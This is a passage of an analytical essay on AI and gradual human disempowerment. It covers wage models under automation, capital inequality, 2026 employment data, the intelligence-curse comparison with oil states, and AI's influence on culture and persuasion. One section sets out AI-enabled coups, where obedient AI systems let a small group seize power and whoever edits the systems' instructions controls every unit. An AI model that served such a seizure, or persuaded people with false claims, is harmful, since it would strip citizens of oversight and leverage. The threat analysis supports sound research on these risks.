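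Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how far pay could fall from a partly automated starting point. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs, and let machines take over the simple ones first. The tasks complement one another, as left and right shoes do. While people are scarce relative to machines, automating a task helps the remaining workers, because cheap machine output makes their own tasks more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Labour stays scarce only as long as

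$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K$ is the stock of capital, $L$ is the number of workers (both in units that do the same amount of work) and $\Phi$ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Beyond that point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people go back to work that machines also do, and competition for jobs holds every wage to what a machine earns.

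With ten units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Wages start to fall before that point. In one illustration with that much capital and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Just before the drop, a worker looking back on her career would have good reason to think automation had benefited her.

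Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, which differ in how tasks are distributed and how fast machines reach them:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
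| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again from about year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because people keep building machines until labour is scarce again for the tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh describe the general pattern as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Slower automation helps workers but reduces output somewhat. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest or judge, also helps workers, even when machines could do those jobs.

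The paper's starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 in the model's units. After the collapse, the wage is 0.50, nearly two thirds lower. Workers in the model would earn the same amount with no machines at all, so the result is consistent with Restrepo's island argument that workers do no worse than they would in a world without machines. The idea that wages can fall while output rises is old. The economist Paul Krugman recounts how David Ricardo came to believe it during the Industrial Revolution, after changing his mind about machinery.

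Both papers include one way for pay to keep rising after full automation. So far $A$ has stayed fixed except when software improved. If AI also does research, every worker and every chip may become more productive each year. When Korinek and Suh add automated research to their model, the returns to both labour and capital rise. In Restrepo's version, scientific knowledge multiplies all output, including wages. Workers could then grow richer for decades while their share of income fell towards zero, which would be relative but not absolute disempowerment.

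The transition claim depends a great deal on how suddenly pay would fall. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute limits automation, wages in each occupation change gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and a lack of better algorithms limits automation instead, pay for a skill drops abruptly when a machine masters the last task that people with that skill can do. Until then, those people may earn a large premium. Pension funds and mortgage lenders could plan for gradual changes much more easily than for abrupt drops.

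### Land, energy and the cost of staying alive

Restrepo's argument assumes that the thousand workers have an island to go to. They would be priced out if the AI economy would pay more for the land than they could produce on it. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee does not hold if production depends on scarce resources other than labour and compute.

Korinek and Suh put such a resource into their model, something like land or minerals whose total quantity nobody can increase. As machines multiply, each machine and each worker has less of it to work with. If the resource receives a fixed fraction $m$ of income, then once machines can do everything, the wage is proportional to

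$$(K + L)^{-m}.$$

In the example of the 8 billion workers, compute and labour together grew 890-fold. If land and energy took 10% of income, that growth would cut pay by about half. At 30%, pay would fall to about 13% of its original level. Korinek and Suh find that even in the business-as-usual scenario, a fixed resource with a 10% share is enough to make wages peak after about ten years and labour lose its scarcity after about twenty-five. Wages in their model eventually stop falling, because people stop adding machines once the return is too low.

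Neither paper includes a subsistence level, and nothing in the mathematics keeps wages above what people need to live. Suppose the compute needed to replace a clerk for a day costs $3. No employer will pay her more than that. She can live on $3 a day if automated farms and building firms have brought the cost of food and rent down to $2, but not if demand for land from data centres and solar farms has pushed it up to $5.

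Restrepo replies to the concern about scarcity that AI would probably help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, Restrepo argues, wages and land rents combined would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. This second reply is true of people in total, but many people never own any land, whereas everyone is born with their own labour.

### What the discussants doubt

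Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute could replace everyone. For example, spectators pay to watch human athletes struggle. They also note that as people grow richer, they spend a larger part of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. This breaks the assumption of constant returns, at least if $F$ represents what people enjoy as well as what they make. If much of that extra spending went to people rather than machines, labour could keep a larger share of income than Restrepo expects.

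Restrepo answers, in the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, that even an art form everyone considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages for only a few people. This seems right for sport, where millions can watch the same match. It is less convincing for nursing or teaching small children, where one person can look after only a few others, so a lasting preference for human company would create many jobs. Nobody has measured how strong that preference would be if a human cost fifty times as much as an AI.

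Their objection about power is harder to answer within economics. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add. If a few shareholders came to own most of the economy, they might gain enough political influence to change the rules for how people are paid.

The discussants also doubt the second premise. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Without further gains of either kind, more compute would cost proportionally more. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which human labour remained cheaper than automation for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That would be a reason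 to expect the labour share to fall later, and the authors think the transition might then matter more than its end.

### Could people live on capital instead?

If wages shrink to a small fraction of income, the obvious substitute is a share of the income from machines. In a fast-growing economy, even a small holding might be enough. In the Korinek and Suh simulations, output growth settles at 18% a year after full automation. A household that started with $10,000 in a fund tracking the whole economy, and spent from it at the average rate, would have about $270,000 after twenty years, while a household with no initial investment would have no returns to draw on.

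Many households are in the second position. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, quotes a similar figure from Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, who says 40% of Americans lack meaningful exposure to capital markets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is property, mostly their own homes. Trammell expects the value of a cheap house in Kansas City to lag far behind, because the house provides shelter but contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

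Trammell uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient for US income before redistribution is now 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, it would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. Ownership of shares is much more concentrated than ownership of houses, and Trammell thinks 0.95 is plausible even if everyone afterwards saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

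The fastest-growing companies are the hardest for ordinary savers to buy into. Private firms, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A young AI company's value lies mainly in technology it wants to keep secret. A large investor can send experts to inspect that technology, and so will pay more for shares than a small saver who has to guess what they're worth. Small savers still get some exposure through listed companies that own stakes in private ones. Trammell acknowledges that AI might make it easier to value private firms or to pool small savings, which would narrow the gap between small savers and large investors.

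Until now, inequality of this kind has partly corrected itself. When the rich built more factories, they needed more workers to run them, which raised wages and reduced the return on the next factory. If the machines run themselves, that correction disappears, and the people who save most own a growing share of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to belong eventually to the heirs of those who were richest at the transition, unless governments tax capital heavily, and ideally worldwide. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that their essay treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ. Wear matters because a chip that lasts three years has to earn the price of its replacement before it makes its owner any richer.

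For someone with no other income, capital is also riskier than a wage, as Duvenaud pointed out about pensioners. Suppose Ann earns £30,000 a year from her job and has £60,000 in savings. Beth cannot find paid work and gets the same income from £750,000 invested at 4%. A market crash permanently halves both their savings. Ann loses £30,000, which she can replace in ten years by saving a tenth of her pay. Beth's income falls to £15,000. If she needs £25,000 a year to live, she has to sell assets, which reduces her income further, and she runs out of money after about 23 years, despite having started with more than twelve times Ann's savings. The same would happen if she lost the same amount to fraud, a bad investment or a government that stopped respecting her ownership of it.

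### Jobs and pay in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the most-discussed evidence on how AI is affecting work. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. In the occupations where AI could do the most, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen 16% relative to other occupations, after accounting for other changes at each firm.

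In August 2026 the same economists published an update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of the youngest group fell by about 11% in highly exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in highly exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers. Employers appear to be hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Base pay has hardly changed.

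Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before many people used generative AI. In the new data, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the method used.

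Other American data show little effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, before and after AI spread through workplaces, and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either group. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford policy institute, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

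Both findings can be true. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the payroll figures for programmers, but she isn't unemployed. She may well earn less than she would have as a programmer, but neither unemployment rates nor the base pay of the remaining programmers would show that loss.

Results from other countries are also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports an ifo Institute finding that full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations in Germany had dropped from about 279,000 to 239,000 since late 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. In a study of all 27 EU member states, the EU agency Eurofound found that hiring had slowed for both young and middle-aged workers. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues,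 found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

The Canadian figures fit least well with the claim that AI is reducing youth hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* cites Statistics Canada data showing that, between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. One of the researchers points to tariffs, immigration and over-hiring during the pandemic as other possible explanations.

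The studies make it unlikely that AI had caused large job losses by late 2026, but plausible that it had made some first jobs harder to get. They provide little evidence for or against Restrepo's model or Korinek and Suh's. Both models concern an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, whereas SIEPR reports that, by the most conservative estimate, about 20% of US firms use AI at all. Wages would also be steady at this stage in several of the scenarios. In the baseline AGI scenario, pay rises slightly before it collapses, so a few years of rising pay would not distinguish it from business as usual.

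The models also assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, but so far pay has held steady while young people have missed out on jobs. A better test would be an occupation in which AI could already do all the work. Restrepo's model implies that pay there would fall to the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, then rise and fall with that cost, even for people who kept their jobs.

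## Would governments still serve citizens whose work they did not need?

If machines earned nearly all of a country's income, most people would depend on the state to protect the savings they lived on or to pay them a share of what other people's machines earned. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments would have little reason to do either. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries whose income comes from their people's work.

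### From revenue to neglect

Drago and Laine think states look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. They argue that people would stop bringing in money first, and that this would remove much of their power to threaten those in charge.

Suppose a government spends £100,000 educating a child, and her education raises her earnings by £10,000 a year for forty years. If the government taxes the increase at 30%, it collects £120,000, which is £20,000 more than it spent. If an AI system does the job she would have had, she never earns the extra money and the government doesn't recover what it spent. The government may still have plenty of revenue, because it taxes the company that owns the system. Drago and Laine expect governments to respond by spending less on people, including on schools, infrastructure and welfare.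 The people who lose these services can't strike, because they have no work, and they have little money to campaign, so each cut makes the next one easier.

Parents might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that this doesn't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other governments came to rely on AI for revenue as these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. This would show only that governments' incentives had changed, so we would also have to look at their spending to see whether they had acted on them.

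Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to build up other industries, and an oil state still needs people to pump the oil, keep the accounts and guard the palace. AI could do all of those jobs. They also think a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind a competing state that did not.

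How far a generous country would fall behind depends on whether its citizens receive a share of output or a fixed amount. Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year and can invest half of it, and every 2 invested adds 1 to the next year's output. The less generous country invests the full half and grows by 25% a year. If the generous country takes a tenth of its output out of investment each year and gives it to its citizens, it grows by 20%, and after twenty years the other country's economy is 2.3 times as large. If it instead gives them a fixed 10 a year, the other country's lead never exceeds 25%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that competition would threaten people's share of a growing economy much more than their upkeep.

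### How closely AI income resembles oil

A rentier state gets its income from a resource rather than from taxes on its people's work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the economist Hussein Mahdavy with the modern sense of the term. Ross also quotes a stricter definition by Hazem Beblawi, in which foreigners pay the income, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help produce it.

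AI would fit the last of these conditions even better than oil does, but it fits the others badly. Many of an AI company's customers would live in the same country, and the profits would reach shareholders before the treasury. A government funded by taxes on five companies would also depend on those companies. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had previously funded them. AI companies could gain the kind of influence those merchants lost, which would be bad for ordinary citizens but would still limit what rulers could do.

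The comparison also applies only to some countries. A country that rented all its AI from abroad would be more like an oil importer, and its government would lose income tax revenue without gaining a windfall.

### What happened to countries with oil

Ross, a political scientist, tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using 113 states and the years 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated an equation of this form:

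$$\text{Regime}_{t} = a + b_1\,\text{Oil}_{t-5} + b_2\,\text{Minerals}_{t-5} + b_3\ln(\text{Income}_{t-5}) + \dots$$

Oil is the value of a country's fuel exports as a percentage of its national income. The five-year delay makes it more likely that the estimate reflects oil's effect on politics rather than the reverse. The remaining terms account for the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, OECD membership and events that affected every country in a given year. The estimate for $b_1$ was −0.035, so a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, with fuel exports worth about 45% of national income, would lose about 1.5 points.

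Other minerals had a similar effect, while exports of food and other farm products did no harm. Ross points out that farming employs far more people for the same value of exports. This result best supports Drago and Laine's argument, since it suggests that the damage comes from wealth that takes few workers to produce, not from exports in general.

Ross's tests of why oil has this effect were less conclusive. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect, instead of one. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though they did not employ more soldiers.

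Comparing countries in this way has a serious problem. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so its politics today may owe little to oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, although nearly all his other variables also lost significance.

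Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo designed their 2011 study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, to address this objection. They assembled much longer historical records, including the share of government revenue from oil, gas and minerals, and tested whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely on such income. They found no evidence of this, and some estimates suggested a benefit to democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, likewise found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil liberties.

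Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than its others, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that this is because oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who therefore have less reason to fear elections. This would not apply to AI if the rich owned it, because taxing the income from AI would then mean taxing them.

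Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered Haber and Menaldo in 2014 by arguing that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profit. If they are right, AI's effect on governments depends greatly on whether states or shareholders receive the income from it. Ross had already narrowed the general claim in his 2013 review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, where he found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. That is a reason to worry about people who already live under dictators, but it is much weaker evidence that a windfall would turn a working democracy into a dictatorship.

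### Would good institutions prevent the curse?

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped. It invests its oil income in a state fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and it is among the richest and most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine accept that good government alone achieved this. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many other countries could do what Norway did. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a competent civil service.

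A second reason for doubt is that Norway's government has always needed its citizens' work and taxes. Fuel exports came to 13% of national income in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than fuel. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while its people work and pay taxes, but nobody has seen what such a democracy does when they don't.

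Ross's results might seem to offer rich countries more comfort. He considers a country of 20 million people that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. It loses 0.93 points of democracy if income per head was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. This is largely a matter of arithmetic. If $w$ is the size of the windfall relative to the country's earlier income, his estimates imply a change of about

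$$-3.46\,\frac{w}{1+w} + 0.92\ln(1+w).$$

The same oil field is worth 62.5% of the poor country's income and about 6% of the richer one's, and the formula comes close to both of his figures. But its result depends only on $w$, so a rich country whose AI windfall was worth 62.5% of its income would lose as much as the poor one. The formula has no term that would let good institutions reduce the loss.

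People can also benefit from a windfall without democracy. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a believable threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

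This counts against the intelligence curse, since Omanis gained from a ruler who did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who spends out of fear can return to repression once the fear has passed, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would give rulers much less reason to fear revolt. Their answer is plausible, but the argument then depends mainly on whether AI makes governments impossible to overthrow, and less on the loss of jobs.

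### Taxes, armies and the vote

The historical version of the argument is that rulers granted rights to people whose money and military service they needed. The sociologist Charles Tilly described European states as products of war, in which kings had to bargain for taxes and recruits with the people who could supply them. The political scientist Margaret Levi concluded that people agree to military service more readily when they trust the government and believe that others are doing their part. Australians, for instance, voted against overseas conscription in 1916 and 1917, and their government did not impose it.

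In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said competition favored countries that offered freedom, private property and self-determination, because these were the most effective way to produce growth. Drago and Laine give a much older, military example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. When iron became plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, power and wealth spread more widely. The same reasoning suggests that if AI weapons needed no infantry, power could again be concentrated among whoever owned them.

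Some extensions of the vote fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of a war they had fought in, and the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam. Other cases don't fit, such as Prussia, which conscripted men from 1814 but kept a voting system weighted by wealth until 1918, and New Zealand, which gave women the vote in 1893 without wanting them as soldiers. The evidence on taxes is also mixed. Ross cites a study of Jordan that linked a fall in foreign aid in the 1980s to stronger demands for representation, but also cites John Waterbury's conclusion that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts without producing pressure for democracy.

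There is also statistical evidence that governments do more for citizens whose service they need. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War afterwards taxed the rich much more heavily than countries that did not, and that extending the vote to more people had much less effect on those taxes. This suggests that people gain less from the vote when they have nothing else to bargain with.

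Mass armies may have helped people win the vote without being necessary for keeping it. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Both now rely on small professional forces, and neither took the vote away from the millions of men it no longer wanted as soldiers. This is only limited reassurance, because both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and human-level AI would remove that need too.

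### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even professional soldiers may disobey orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had tanks on the streets, but the elite troops they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always succeed. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the leadership removed him and found others who would go. Still, anyone trying to seize a country has had to persuade or frighten thousands of people, any of whom might warn the intended victims.

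In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI systems that obey it to take or keep power without the human cooperation this would otherwise require. Davidson, who worries more about such coups than about gradual disempowerment, has co-written a report on them. If an AI system carried out every order from the head of government, a leader who lost an election could use it to try to stay in power.

Xu's superiors could look for a more willing general because each general made up his own mind. But if an entire force ran on copies of one AI system that reliably rejected unlawful orders, its commanders would find no willing unit. If someone altered the system's instructions, though, every unit would change sides at once, so whoever controlled those instructions would matter more than any general does now.

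Governments might also have more reason to repress their citizens. Duvenaud expects people whose only income is a state payment to become full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead. He told Wiblin that states can tolerate protest today because most people have jobs to go to, and that a state that tolerated it could not survive if 30 or 40% of its citizens had unlimited time to block roads. Governments have also had to let people move about freely because employers need staff. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people with so much time and AI assistance ought to be more powerful than before. Duvenaud agreed, and said this was why governments would take away their freedoms.

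He may be too pessimistic about what the protesters would want. People who were comfortable and had a fair say would have less reason to protest, and paying them would probably be cheaper than policing them. His prediction is more convincing for governments that had already let incomes fall.

### Why states look after pensioners

The treatment of pensioners is the clearest evidence against the claim that states neglect people they don't need. Rich countries pay pensioners an income for decades and give them a large share of all medical care, even though most of them are a net cost to the treasury. Whether states would continue to do this after full automation depends on why they do it now.

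One explanation is that older people vote in large numbers and parties fear them. If so, automation would strengthen the position of people without work, since they would include nearly everyone and could outvote the owners of the machines. They would not have to demand a large share. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it shared equally would give each person as much as today's average output per head. Duvenaud fears that recipients would instead compete with one another, each group arguing that its way of life deserved more of a fixed sum, although he admits that they could also combine to enlarge the sum.

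But autocracies pay pensions too. Germany introduced state pensions in 1889, when its parliament could not dismiss the government, and the Soviet Union paid them without holding a free election. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend significantly more on pensions than non-democracies with similar incomes and populations. Ross cites a study of Latin America in which democracies spent more on social programmes. Votes probably help, but they can't fully explain why governments pay pensions.

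Pensioners' working relatives may explain more of why states pay pensions. Workers expect to grow old themselves, but they would also have to feed their own parents if the state did not. States pay childless pensioners too, which shows that officials follow the rules without checking whether a pensioner has working children. It doesn't show that the rules would have enough support if no pensioner had them. After full automation, there would be no workers left to support pensions for their parents' sake or their own.

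People also tend to believe that pensioners have earned their pensions. This belief could survive automation for a generation, because the people it protected would have worked. Their grandchildren would not have worked, so supporting them would need a different justification, perhaps like the one many states have for supporting people who have been unable to work since birth. But that group is small, and most of its members have relatives who work.

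Governments still support pensioners, which disproves the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which a government abandons people as soon as they stop being useful. Pensioners are weaker evidence about a country where nobody is useful, because they are a minority and the majority has its own reasons to support them. The small Gulf monarchies may be the closest example of such a country. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there, and citizens live comfortably on oil money but cannot vote their rulers out.

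### The king's example

Most constitutions would still describe the people as sovereign after AI had taken over the work. People disagree about whether this formal power would give citizens any real power, and both sides have used the British monarchy to argue their case.

Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its ancestors collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they charged and could spend the proceeds. The office still bears the king's title, but he does not set its rates or decide how the government spends the money. Kulveit expects something similar to happen to voters and ministers, who would keep their titles while AI systems did the governing. Duvenaud described to Wiblin how elections could lose their force without anyone cancelling them. Every party would promise to keep humans in charge. Whichever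 party won would find that competition with other countries made the promise too expensive to keep. Voters would then try another party, with the same result.

The objection that the English crown lost its power violently applies to Kulveit's example too. If AI followed that precedent, some governments would fall by force, and others would then give up power peacefully to avoid being overthrown. Another of Davidson's readers doubted that medieval kings had ever held the power they claimed. The great landowners put up with a king because his court settled their quarrels, and they removed him if he became intolerable.

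Before his war with Parliament, Charles I had ruled without it for eleven years. He recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament's control over taxes gave it leverage over him and the kings who followed. A king with a steady income from machines, and an army of them, could have continued to rule without Parliament. This history therefore supports Drago and Laine's link between revenue and leverage better than it supports Kulveit's account of a gradual, unnoticed loss of power.

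The British monarchy can reassure people who care more about comfort than influence. Parliament still pays the royal family to live in palaces more than three centuries after the crown lost most of its power, although the country could manage without their work. But the family lives that way because other people allow it, and supporting one family costs a rich country almost nothing. Even a low cost doesn't guarantee support, since the French executed Louis XVI in 1793 although keeping him would also have cost France very little.

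## Would people still shape their own beliefs, relationships and culture?

Britain supports its royal family partly because many British people like having one. If machines did all the work, everyone's income might depend in a similar way on what the people in charge believed others deserved. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could come to shape those beliefs as well. They use "culture" to cover beliefs, customs, values, art and media, and describe it as a kind of evolution in which some competing ideas gain followers and last while others die out.

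### Why ideas have needed people

Cultural evolution doesn't particularly favour ideas that are good for people. A bread recipe spreads because it is useful, but a chain letter spreads by frightening its readers. Still, every idea has so far needed people to spread it, which has limited the harm it could do. People ruined by an idea can't pass it on for long, and communities with ruinous customs tend to lose out to their neighbours.

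Suppose members of a sect fast so severely that they survive for one year on average, and each member makes half a convert a year. The sect soon dies out. Now suppose AI accounts also win 1,000 converts a year, however many members are alive. If $N$ is the number of members,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 1000 + 0.5N - N,$$

and membership settles at 2,000. The sect then kills 2,000 people a year for as long as the accounts keep running.

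AI would also make competition between communities a weaker check on destructive cultures. If half the adults in a country gave up work for a destructive movement today, the country would become poorer and weaker than its rivals. If machines did the work, output would hardly fall. Davidson rejects much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he praises this point and agrees that cultural evolution becomes more frightening once nobody needs human labour.

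The old limit still allowed serious harm. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and the practice could last because it crippled girls without stopping them from having children. The limit would not vanish as soon as AI could write and argue well, because the sect's accounts run on computers that need electricity and repairs. An idea that destroyed the people who do this work would eventually shut down the accounts too, so the limit would disappear completely only if machines could maintain themselves.

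### When AI helps people write

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace people in creating ideas, spreading them and selecting which ones survive. AI can already produce songs, stories and essays cheaply and tailor them to each customer, so human work could become a small share of what people read and watch. A company could also use AI to test thousands of versions of a slogan, much as websites already test headlines, and find the most gripping one before anybody had learned to resist it. People who still do their own writing often accept an AI assistant's suggestions.

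In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They had 45 write alone and let the other 55 use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, however they chose. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who had the model generate much of their text. But only 27 people did this, and they did so by choice. People without a firm opinion may be more likely to let a model write for them, so this doesn't prove the model made anyone neutral.

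The same researchers' second test avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each draft and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to three language models to revise. A program then turned each text into a set of coordinates, with texts of similar meaning close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a model's grammar correction, the essay said that America would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

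Other experiments have found that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews several of them and considers the evidence partial. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a brainstorming study in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were less varied because the model gave different people similar suggestions. The paper also points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which tells us little about people who write with AI's help.

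Whether a whole population converges may depend on whether everyone uses the same assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to an assistant over many documents, and finds that they can end up with one shared style or keep separate ones. As a simplified example, suppose each document moves a writer's style a tenth of the way towards the assistant's. If two writers share an unchanging assistant, the difference between them falls after twenty documents to

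$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

of what it was. If each writer has an assistant that has adapted to them, most of the difference can last.

### AI as a persuader

A political campaign needs people to speak for it. They get tired, they can hold only one conversation at a time, and some of them will leave if the message becomes too extreme. A campaign that used persuasive AI could manage with far fewer of them.

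*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with participants who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

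| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them then practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

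The AI systems lost their advantage over these coached debaters only when the researchers held them to human speed, with messages of about 50 words and a wait of about 90 seconds before each one. Normally the systems answered almost at once with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. An idea could therefore spread because its supporters can afford more AI-written claims, whether or not the claims are true.

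In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

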